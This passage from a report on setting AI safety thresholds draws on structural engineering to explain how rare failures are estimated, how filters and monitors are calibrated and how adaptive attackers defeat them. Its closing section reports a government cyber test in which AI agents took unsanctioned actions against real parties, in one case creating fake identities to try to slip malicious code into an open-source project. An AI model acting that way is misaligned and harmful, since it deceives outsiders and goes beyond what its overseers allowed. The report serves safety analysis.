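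### The cost of learning from failures

The algorithm has to let the system fail to find the right weight. It also keeps testing, because every safe action lowers λ a little and makes failure more likely. With a target of 5 percent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day might cause 50 failures a day indefinitely, and the people affected have usually not agreed to take part.

This is acceptable when failures do little harm. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt and drops more of them as the belt speeds up. The update rule adjusted the speed, and the average share of failed attempts stayed within the 5 percent target. Each failure did little harm, and the robot detected it at once.

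Ellingwood rejected revising building codes by trial and error when an error may have unacceptable consequences. The new algorithm adjusts the setting much faster and with a proven bound, but his objection still applies where a single failure would be serious.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid some of the failures by learning from an old system already known to be safe enough. They limit how much more often a new system may take an action than the old one did. With a limit of 3, if the old system took an action 2 percent of the time, the new one can take it up to about 6 percent of the time. They use the old system's record to choose the limit, giving more weight to actions the new system would take more often. This keeps the new system's expected loss within the target from its first day.

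The method works only if the same kinds of request keep arriving, and even then its guarantee holds only on average. It also rules out any action that the old system never took, because any multiple of a zero probability is still zero. This protects users from untested behaviour but prevents the new system from discovering anything entirely new.

None of these methods suits a failure that must not happen even once. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, for which developers should also monitor individual actions.

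## Setting the parameter when failures are rare or unseen

A developer can soon tell whether the conservatism parameter is strict enough if the system fails once in 20 actions, but may have no evidence for years if the system should fail less than once in a million actions. The developer then has to choose the setting from tests without failures, a calculation, or both.

### What a clean test record shows

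Suppose a system passes all n tests, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. If its failure probability is p, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident, in the statistical sense, that the failure probability is below about 3/n.

Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, or about 47,000 if one test fails. (Conformal risk control, described earlier, needs only about a third as many clean examples, but its guarantee holds only on average.)

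Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of a one in a billion chance of failure per flight hour would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once doesn't shorten this enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

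Fixing each bug and predicting the reliability of the corrected program does not help much either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to about 8 in 10,000 after the sixth. They found that if this trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

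The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the 1990s about what they called "ultra-high" requirements. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that a system can fall short of the requirement and still be good enough to pass any affordable amount of testing. Western aviation regulators responded by accepting evidence that the developer followed high-quality practices, instead of asking for statistical proof that the software meets the limit.

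AI developers can often test much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day, and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the aviation standard. But someone would have to decide whether each of about 420 million answers is right. A developer might reasonably test down to a rate of 1 in a million for harms that a program can recognise, but checking even 30,000 answers is a lot of work when only an expert can recognise the harm.

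### Adding what people knew beforehand

A developer usually has some belief about the failure rate before testing begins. Bayesian inference combines that belief with test results, but the usual version requires a full probability distribution for the belief, which is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The method then finds the distribution that fits this belief and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

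Suppose the target is 1 in 10,000, and before any tests the assessor is 90 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in a million. The least favourable distribution puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in a million and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After 7,500 clean tests, the bad system had a 47 percent chance of such a record and the good one had a 99 percent chance. The odds that the system is bad are therefore

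(0.10 × 0.47) / (0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 1/19

which means that the assessor can now be 95 percent confident. The same calculation for other starting beliefs gives the following numbers.

| Confidence before testing that failures are at most 1 in a million | Clean tests needed for 95 percent confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43,700 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 94% | 1,900 |

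An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs almost as many tests as the 30,000 required by the simple rule. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, showing that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. With 90 percent prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than that target, it takes 69 million miles.

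So the method rewards confidence, which is often misplaced. The control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had gone through expensive development and checking, but according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), it was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, their paper, also mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where an advance assessment was badly wrong.

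Even a small doubt about an assessment can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) imagines a system with a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall probability is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or 1 in 1,000. He recommends looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If the assessor could show that the figure is at most 1 in 10,000 in any case, the total would fall to about 1 in 100,000. For an AI agent, a backup claim might be that it can't reach any payment system, so that a useless filter would still do limited damage.

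A single failure can also undo a very long clean record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In one calculation, after about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the assessor needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. That is roughly a thousand times the number given by a calculation that ignored the type of failure. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of correct decisions was enough to regain that confidence.

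Clean records are also less convincing when the tests resemble each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this by including the assessor's beliefs about whether one failure makes another more likely. Salako and Muhammad found that with any doubt about independence, confidence at first rises with the number of clean tests and then falls, eventually towards zero. This can happen because a system that stays in easy conditions can go a very long time without failing even if it is unsafe elsewhere. A developer who writes 300 prompts and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 tests. If the system treats all versions of a prompt alike, those tests count as only 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100.

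### How engineers calculate a collapse nobody has seen

Structural engineers faced the same shortage of failures. They measure loads in standing buildings and the strength of members in laboratories, then use mechanics to work out when the load would exceed the strength, so they don't need to count failures.

Estimating the failure probability from measurements of strength and load takes far less evidence than testing it directly. The hypothetical beam from the start of this report has a β of 3.0 and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, so proving its reliability directly would take about 3,000 beams with no failures. With 50 strength tests and 50 load surveys, an engineer would typically know each standard deviation to within about 10 percent. If both were 10 percent higher than estimated, β would be 2.7 and the failure probability about 3 in 1,000. With a hundred measurements, the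 engineer can therefore estimate the failure probability to within a factor of about three, provided that the averages are right and the distributions have the assumed shape.

AI has candidates for each part of the calculation, but they are much weaker.

| Part of the calculation | For misuse | For accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Skill and time that attackers will spend | How unusual real inputs are |
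| Strength | Skill and time needed to defeat the safeguards | How unusual an input can be before the system errs |
| Model joining them | The steps from a request to a harm | The effect of an unusual input on the system's output |

A developer can measure some of these, for example by having hired attackers record how long they take to get past a filter. The third row is the main difficulty. Engineers know from mechanics how much bending a given weight causes, and they can express load and strength in the same unit. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a few extra hours of an attacker's time, or an unfamiliar phrase in a prompt, will change what a language model does.

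Still, the engineers' approach suggests looking for a quantity that varies among cases where nothing goes wrong. Recording the margin by which each of 30,000 cases passed gives a good deal of information about how close they came to failing, which a list of passes almost entirely lacks.

### Why the shape of the tail matters

Estimating the probability of a rare failure from ordinary margins requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, the extreme part where there are few data or none. Two common choices are the normal distribution and the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest value in a sample, such as a year's highest flood. The table gives the probability, under each distribution, that a value will exceed the mean by at least a given number of standard deviations.

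| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 in 100 | 14 in 100 |
| 2 | 2 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 9 in 10,000 |

The normal and Gumbel distributions give similar probabilities of a score more than one standard deviation above the average. At four standard deviations, the Gumbel probability is about 100 times as high, and at five it is about 3,000 times as high. A developer who set a threshold four standard deviations above the average danger score, expecting 3 failures in 100,000, would get 3 in 1,000 if the scores had a Gumbel tail.

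More data from the middle of a distribution don't show the shape of its tail. A sample of 100 observations would contain none beyond four standard deviations if the distribution were normal, and usually none if it were Gumbel. Structural engineers reduce this problem by comparing new designs with old ones, but an AI developer without a long record of satisfactory systems can't do that.

### Forecasting rare outputs

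*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful margin for language models: the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer, which the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. This probability can be measured even when it is extremely small, because a language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write. Researchers can therefore compute the probability of one particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

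They measure this probability for every prompt in a test set, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to a much larger number of prompts. The trend they assume is that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. It should shrink by a third again for each further factor of ten:

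| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

In this invented case, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, but the forecast is that some prompt will produce one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A different model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000.

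The choice of tail mattered here as well. The main method, which assumes a Gumbel tail, underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, and its average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, underestimated the danger in 72 percent of cases, with an average error of a factor of about 250. If 72 percent of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was still 50, some of the rest must have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

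A developer could repeat such a forecast at several settings and choose the least strict one whose forecast is at most a tenth of the target. The forecast applies only if real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. The simulated attackers also did not adjust their prompts after a refusal. The forecast covers only the model's output, not whether anyone would be hurt.

### Dividing a harm into steps

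A nuclear accident or a cyberattack takes several steps, and each step may be common enough to study even if the whole sequence has never happened. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to an American study of reactor safety in 1975, which divided a catastrophic failure into smaller events and combined their probabilities. If every step has to succeed, the probability of the whole attack is

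P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

where each p is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If an attacker can take either of two routes at some step, as in the cyber study by Anterola and colleagues, the probability for that step is

1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by a software flaw)

The most common mistake is to multiply the average probabilities of each step as though the steps were unrelated. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step half the time, and unskilled ones a tenth of the time. The average chance at each step is 0.3, so multiplying across the five steps gives about 1 in 400. But skilled attackers complete all five steps about 1 time in 32 and unskilled ones almost never do, so the true average is about 1 in 64, more than six times as high. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge leaving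 out such correlations. Jackson and colleagues think these correlations are likely to be strong for AI, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each effect given its causes. In the example, the attacker's skill would be a cause with an arrow to each of the five steps. If an attacker completes the first step, the probability that he is skilled rises from 50 to 83 percent, and his chance of completing the second rises from 30 to 43 percent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* applies this method to phishing, where AI can make messages more convincing, send more of them and choose targets better, but can also help defenders.

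Such networks soon need more probabilities than anyone can supply. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024. The standard form also doesn't allow loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

Experts have to supply many of the numbers. Typically, each expert gives a range for each probability, a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges, and the results show how uncertain the final estimate is. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough. Professional forecasters might partly replace these experts, but it is unclear whether they can judge something as technical as how much a model helps with one step of an attack.

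Some researchers use language models in place of human experts. According to Jackson and colleagues, recent studies found that the models' risk estimates correlated highly with human experts' estimates or with known answers, and that their estimates for cybersecurity were coherent and plausible. Another study found that the models were biased towards familiar contexts and disagreed with each other. None of this shows that their estimates of AI risk are accurate, since there is no true figure to compare them with. Two sets of estimates can also correlate perfectly even if one is always ten times too low. Using a model to estimate the danger of models like itself raises a further problem.

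Nobody has checked these risk models against catastrophes, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest weaker checks, such as changing each input to see which ones matter, or building and comparing several models. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. That agreement would be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first, but not how strict a setting must be.

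For that purpose, a developer needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. Most current risk models cover only some of the ways a harm could occur, so workshop participants thought many of them give only lower bounds. If a lower bound is above the target, the developer knows the setting is too lenient, but if it is below the target, the setting may still not be strict enough.

### Near misses

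Near misses can provide evidence about accidents. Airlines have to report serious incidents as well as crashes, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen throughout the decades these reporting schemes have operated, though other improvements must have contributed.

Suppose an agent has 60 near misses in a million actions, and 1 near miss in 300 would normally become an accident. The accident rate is then 1 in 5 million. Showing this directly would have taken 15 million actions without an accident. The count of 60 is probably right to within about a quarter. The ratio of 300 is much less certain, because people can learn it only from accidents, either this agent's or a similar system's.

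The ratio can also change when the setting does. A stricter filter might stop most of the mild near misses but few of the serious ones. The number of near misses would then fall much more than the danger, and the developer would overestimate how safe the new setting is.

Anthropic used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Harmful requests that the first misses and the second catches could serve as useful near misses. If each classifier misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 1 in 10,000. But a disguise that gets a request past one may well get it past the other, and if they always missed the same requests, both would miss 1 in 100. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to aircraft computers that run several separately written programs, arguing that no practical experiment could establish that the programs fail independently at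 the required level of reliability.

This evidence hardly exists yet for AI. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses for catastrophic risks are not well documented, and that incident reports often omit what the AI system contributed. A developer could start recording near misses with little effort, and would then at least see whether they were becoming more common.

### A certificate that assumes a bell curve

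*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then show that the system stays within that limit using RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a statistical method that needs no access to the system's internals.

RoMA tests a classifier that gives each possible label for a photograph a confidence score. It makes many slightly altered copies of the photograph and records the highest score that any wrong label receives in each. This score varies even when the classifier is right every time, so it is a margin in the engineers' sense. RoMA then tests whether the scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it rescales them and tests again. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the chance that an altered copy would raise a wrong label's score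 above the limit. A version called gRoMA repeats this for many photographs and averages the results.

Levy and Perl report that, on small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 neurons each, the method's estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. It took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and, on slightly larger networks, did not finish within a day.

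Language models were harder to assess because, when researchers changed single letters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, even after rescaling. The estimates were still close. In two cases, RoMA estimated that 94.44 and 93.94 percent of changes were harmless, and the exact figures were 94.61 and 93.84 percent. But the guarantee doesn't apply without a normal distribution. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the certified conditions until the scores are normally distributed, or checking every possible input if there are few enough. Narrowing the conditions could leave the most difficult inputs outside the certificate.

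Accuracy at 94 percent is also weak evidence of accuracy at one failure in a billion, the limit in their example of an automatic braking system. A normal distribution reaches that probability at six standard deviations. A Gumbel distribution gives about 1 in 4,000 at the same point, more than 250,000 times as high. A test on a few thousand scores would probably detect a full Gumbel distribution, but it can't detect a departure from the normal curve that begins at five standard deviations.

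Averaging over photographs adds its own error, which gRoMA bounds with a general rule called Hoeffding's inequality. Under that rule, reducing the error to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence takes more than 2 quintillion photographs. About 4.6 billion tests without a failure would give the same assurance without RoMA. The braking example is an illustration, and nobody has certified a real braking system this way. RoMA seems useful for targets of about 1 in 100, where people can check it, and for finding the conditions where a system is weakest.

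### Starting strict and loosening by stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only widespread use can show that a self-driving car is safe enough, but uncertainty about its safety is a reason not to allow widespread use. Developers usually respond by deploying on a small scale first. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes a first stage in which cars operate in limited areas, often with a safety driver, followed by paid service over a larger area with little or no human help.

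Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly such a programme can grow. They ask how much more operation a clean record supports if people want to be, say, 95 percent confident that it will contain no accident. The answer depends on the prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. These are some of their results:

| Next stage, as a multiple of all operation so far | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
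|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the second row, someone with 82 percent prior confidence can double the total number of runs at each stage. After 1,000 clean runs, the system can do 1,000 more, then 2,000, then 4,000, reaching about a million runs after ten stages. In the worst case the method considers after the first 1,000 runs, the other 18 percent is the prior probability of a fault that had about a 48 percent chance of staying hidden so far, but is common enough to pose a risk of failure in the next stage.

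In the last row, the stage is 100 times as long as the record, so the record adds almost nothing. To be 95 percent confident about that stage, a developer needs 95 percent confidence from the start.

These multiples refer to the amount of use, which can grow quickly. If the next stage may involve five times as much use as the record, one clean year supports five more years when the number of vehicles is constant, but only about 1.45 more when the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month. In one of their examples, five vehicles ran for two years before the factory began adding ten a month. The future period supported by the clean record immediately fell to 10 months. If the factory instead added three a month for the first year, that period never fell below 15.4 months.

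An AI service can grow much faster than a factory. Suppose a million clean conversations support five million more. At a million conversations a day, the service takes five days to reach that limit. If the developer opens the service to everyone and the number rises to 100 million a day, it takes 72 minutes.

Unlike adding vehicles, loosening a conservatism parameter lets the system do things it has not done before. A clean record at a strict setting contains no evidence about the actions the setting blocked. Turner and colleagues advise starting with a high penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful, but this procedure includes no check on the newly allowed actions.

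A developer can get the missing evidence by reviewing what the next setting would allow before allowing it. Suppose a filter's next threshold would release an extra 1 percent of requests. Reviewers examine a random 3,000 of these and find none that would have led to harm. They can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the released requests are harmful, which means the change adds at most 1 harmful request per 100,000 requests overall. If they had sampled from all requests instead, they would have needed to review 300,000 and find none harmful to show the same thing.

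For an agent, the reviewers would also have to simulate what would have happened next, so their answer would be only as good as the simulation. Watching the real outcome is not enough. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor brakes a car, a safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake.

Each stage therefore needs a clean record at the current setting, a review of what the next setting would release, and a limit on how much the system may be used in the next stage. The developer should also decide in advance how far to tighten the setting after a failure. Going back a single stage may not be enough, because one failure can cancel so much earlier evidence.

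### Where the comparison with buildings breaks down

Evidence about steel stays useful because steel made to the same specification behaves much the same from year to year, but AI developers replace their models every few months. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between major updates, and Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after each one. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs everything people knew about the old system.

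Some evidence carries over. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. It assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence that the car met its target from 84 to 90 percent, and a longer winter record would have added little. The car stayed the same in this example, but a new AI model may differ from the old one in ways nobody has listed. Its developer would probably have to assume less confidence that it is no more dangerous, and could reuse less of the record.

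Buildings also fail mostly one at a time. If 10,000 beams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, on average one will fail. If 10,000 copies of one AI model share a flaw, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers it in all of them, the average is still one failure, but usually there are none and very rarely there are 10,000 at once. A clean record is likely either way, so it can't show which kind of risk is present. One benefit of shared flaws is that a failure in any copy reveals a fault in all of them, but this helps only if someone notices it and can correct the rest in time.

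The biggest difference from structural engineering is that AI systems face attackers. The weight of snow on a roof doesn't depend on how strong the roof is, so engineers can measure load and strength separately. Attackers look for the weakest point and try again when they fail. If 1 random attempt in 10,000 gets past a filter, someone who makes 10,000 different attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who succeeds can publish the prompt, and the next person may need only one attempt.

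Almost every method in this section assumes that no attacker is adapting to the system. The 3/n rule requires representative tests, Jones and colleagues' attackers don't adapt, and RoMA excludes deliberate attacks. Overman and Bayati's limit holds against an adversary, but only because their system detects its failures and responds to them. When a rare catastrophe would be caused by an attacker, a clean record mainly shows that no capable attacker has tried hard enough yet. Tests by skilled people who are free to adapt are better evidence, but they measure the effort an attack takes, such as the hours before the first success, rather than the probability of failure.

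## Failures that a calibrated setting does not cover

A load factor protects a building against heavy snow and weak steel, but not against a builder who leaves out most of the bolts. That is a gross error, a mistake that the reliability calculation does not include. JCSS excludes such errors from its targets because it assumes that quality assurance will prevent them. Ellingwood (1987), in *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, wrote that errors cause most structural failures and acknowledged that load and resistance factor design, which he had helped to create, did not account for them.

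### What investigators found after failures

In the winter of 2003, four roof trusses fell in an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, two weeks after it opened. *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that the roof was carrying about a quarter of its design snow load. The failure began in a joint that had only 7 of its 33 dowels. The roof of a Danish cycling arena fell the same winter with no snow on it, mainly because of several mistakes in the structural analysis.

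Larger surveys suggest that such cases are typical. Frühwald and colleagues summarise a study by Walker, who examined 120 failures and judged that larger safety factors could not have prevented 90 percent of them. The most common cause, at 36 percent, was that people had misjudged the loads or how the structure would behave. The 90 percent includes 7 percent for sabotage, natural catastrophes and other unforeseeable events, and 5 percent for unspecified causes, so about 78 percent were clearly due to mistakes.

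Walker attributed none of the failures to an unlucky combination of loads, which is the danger load factors address. Load factors may be the reason such failures were absent, so this finding doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Terwel, Boot and Nelisse studied 741 Dutch cases from newspaper articles, arbitration awards and confidential reports, and traced about 90 percent to human error. In 84 percent of the confidential reports, someone had found the mistake before it did any damage.

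An older survey by Matousek and Schneider covered 800 cases of damage. For 723 of them, the researchers recorded how people had treated the influence that started the damage. In 68 percent of these cases, people had ignored that influence, misjudged it or given it too little weight. In another 22 percent, they had considered the risk and accepted it.

The percentages are rough because the people involved often have reasons to hide their mistakes. The sources also cover some kinds of building more than others. Reinforced concrete was involved in 86 percent of the 604 cases in Eldukair and Ayyub's *Analysis of Recent U.S. Structural and Construction Failures* (1991). Frühwald and colleagues suspect that failures of small timber buildings seldom reached the trade magazine that supplied the data. Ren and colleagues (2024) add that investigators mostly stop once they have found a "human error",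 without looking for the conditions that led to it.

### Why buildings seldom collapse anyway

Buildings seem to collapse less often than engineers calculate, whereas we would expect them to collapse more often if most failures had causes that the calculations leave out. Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, found a median calculated failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 a year and an observed collapse rate of about 1 in 300,000 a year. Both figures exclude earthquakes and floods.

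Part of this difference comes from the definitions. In the calculations, a building fails when the load exceeds the strength at one place in one member, and the damage may be repairable. Proske and Schmid counted a collapse only when all or part of a building came down. The calculated probabilities also ranged from about 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a billion billion.

The other part is what the Joint Research Centre (2024), in a guideline for geotechnical engineers, calls hidden safety. Engineers simplify their models on the safe side, for example by ignoring the extra strength that steel gains after it yields. They also tend to design a structure around its most critical member, which leaves the others stronger than necessary. Terwel and colleagues think this reserve helps to explain why so few Dutch residents die in structural failures, about 1 in 100 million a year. (That figure comes from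 three deaths in 17 years, and one large disaster would have changed it completely.)

Suppose 90 percent of the observed collapses came from gross errors. The causes that the calculations cover would then bring down only about 1 building in 3 million each year, roughly a thirtieth of the calculated rate. The calculations would greatly overestimate the risk from ordinary loads and strengths while leaving out most of the real danger. A close match between an AI developer's observed and calculated failure rates therefore does not show that the calculation is right. The developer also cannot count on a hidden safety margin, especially if the blocking threshold is only as strict as a cap on false alarms allows.

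The reserve also depends on how many errors people make. Proske and Schmid found high collapse rates in several developing countries. Researchers often blame these rates on human error and poor training. If that explanation is correct, Proske and Schmid write, modern codes apply in those countries only to a limited extent. Similarly, an AI setting that works well for the developer who calibrated it could work poorly for a company with no safety staff.

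### What engineers add, and what AI can copy

The Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994) recommends training, testing and outside verification to reduce errors, and damage-tolerant design to limit the effects of those that remain. Structure magazine similarly recommends peer review, redundancy and controllable failure modes for buildings.

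An apartment building in Maastricht lacked several of these protections. Five of its balconies collapsed in 2003, a few months after completion, and two people died. According to Terwel and colleagues, the designers had moved the supporting columns towards the edge of the balconies, onto a narrow concrete ridge, and the lowest slab was made thinner during construction to save money. When cracks appeared, the builders added a steel support. The ridge later gave way, leaving the columns above it without support. A court fined the responsible engineer €22,500 for not checking the ridge properly and not investigating further after the cracks appeared.

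Independent checking, as used in engineering, also works well for an AI system's configuration. A second person can confirm that the filter is on, that its threshold is the approved one and that the safe fallback works. The model itself is harder to check, because nobody can reliably work out what it will do from its weights in the way an engineer can recalculate a beam from the drawings.

AI systems may be easier to inspect than buildings. A developer can send known harmful requests to the live system every hour and raise an alarm if one gets through. This would quickly reveal that someone had switched off a filter, but it would miss any weakness that the test requests don't trigger.

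A ductile steel beam bends a long way before it breaks, but language models have no dependable equivalent of ductility. A small change in a prompt can turn a refusal into a complete harmful answer. The developer can instead make the consequences more gradual by setting spending limits or delaying irreversible actions.

Ductile structures also give warning. At least 168 of the 401 newspaper cases in the Dutch study had visible signs, such as cracks or unusual bending, before the full damage occurred. Cracks in an Amsterdam plaza led to the evacuation of nearby homes, shops and offices. Investigators then found serious flaws, and the only damage was financial. But many cracks are harmless, and in Maastricht people saw the cracks and misunderstood them.

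A sudden rise in blocked actions could be a similar warning from an AI agent, but the agent may finish a harmful action within seconds, so the warning helps only if it pauses the agent automatically. JCSS wants higher reliability for members that would collapse without warning. By the same reasoning, an agent should have a stricter setting for deleting files than for drafting a message that a person will read before it goes out.

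Alternative load paths let the rest of a structure carry the load when one part fails. Engineers design the anchors of a retaining wall, for example, so that if one fails, its neighbours can carry its load. The best AI counterpart is a restriction that still works when the filter fails, such as limiting the system to read-only access to a database. A second filter is a weaker counterpart because both filters may miss the same request.

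### Heger's objection to the new standards

The structural engineer Frank Heger thought the new American load factors had reduced safety. Heger (1980) objected that the statistics behind them left out important uncertainties in dead load and snow load. In *Public Safety* (1993), he argued that typical steel beams were significantly less reliable under the 1986 steel specification than under the old allowable stress method, despite the denial of any reduction in the specification's commentary. He also wrote that failure investigations and peer reviews had found larger variations in dead load than a factor of 1.2 allowed for. He wanted a joint committee of practising engineers to revise the factors, and interim factors that would keep the old level of reliability until the revision was done.

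Rosowsky, Hassan and Phani Kumar replied in *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel* (1994). They found that the old method gave inconsistent safety under different load combinations, while the new factors for steel beams assumed a fairly consistent β of about 2.6. They accepted that engineers might need better ways to estimate dead load, but thought arbitrarily increasing its factor could make designs too conservative.

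The earlier steel beam example suggests that both sides were partly right. The table compares the old factor of safety of 5/3 with the new load factors and a resistance factor of 0.90.

| Live load divided by dead load | Change in required strength | β under the old method | β under the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% less | 3.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 2% less | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| 5 | 2% more | 2.33 | 2.42 |

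β is much more uniform under the new method, as the reply argued. But the beam that carries mostly dead load loses a good deal of its margin, and its notional failure probability becomes about nine times as high.

That beam is also the most sensitive to mistakes about dead load. The 1980 calibration assumed that real dead loads average 5 percent more than the designer's figure. If the true average were 25 percent more, β for this beam would fall from 2.56 to about 1.9. Heger's evidence can't establish the true average, because investigators study buildings where something has gone wrong. The committee should raise the factor if most designers underestimate dead load, but if a few designers forget a layer of concrete, better checking would fix the problem without adding steel to every other building.

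### How AI failures get around the setting

An AI developer can calibrate a setting correctly and still lose its protection by configuring it wrongly. For example, a developer who wrongly assumes that Gemini's adjustable filters are on by default will release an app without them. Someone might also copy a penalty weight from a system whose rewards are 100 times smaller, and the penalty would then have almost no effect.

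People sometimes disable safeguards on purpose. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off.

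AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model created fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The Record, a news site, quotes AISI's admission that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

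A stricter threshold on the cyber safeguards would have made no difference because they were turned off. Turning them off is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but the laboratory then has to contain what the model does. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The test is also weak evidence of how often the released models, with their safeguards on, would do the same.

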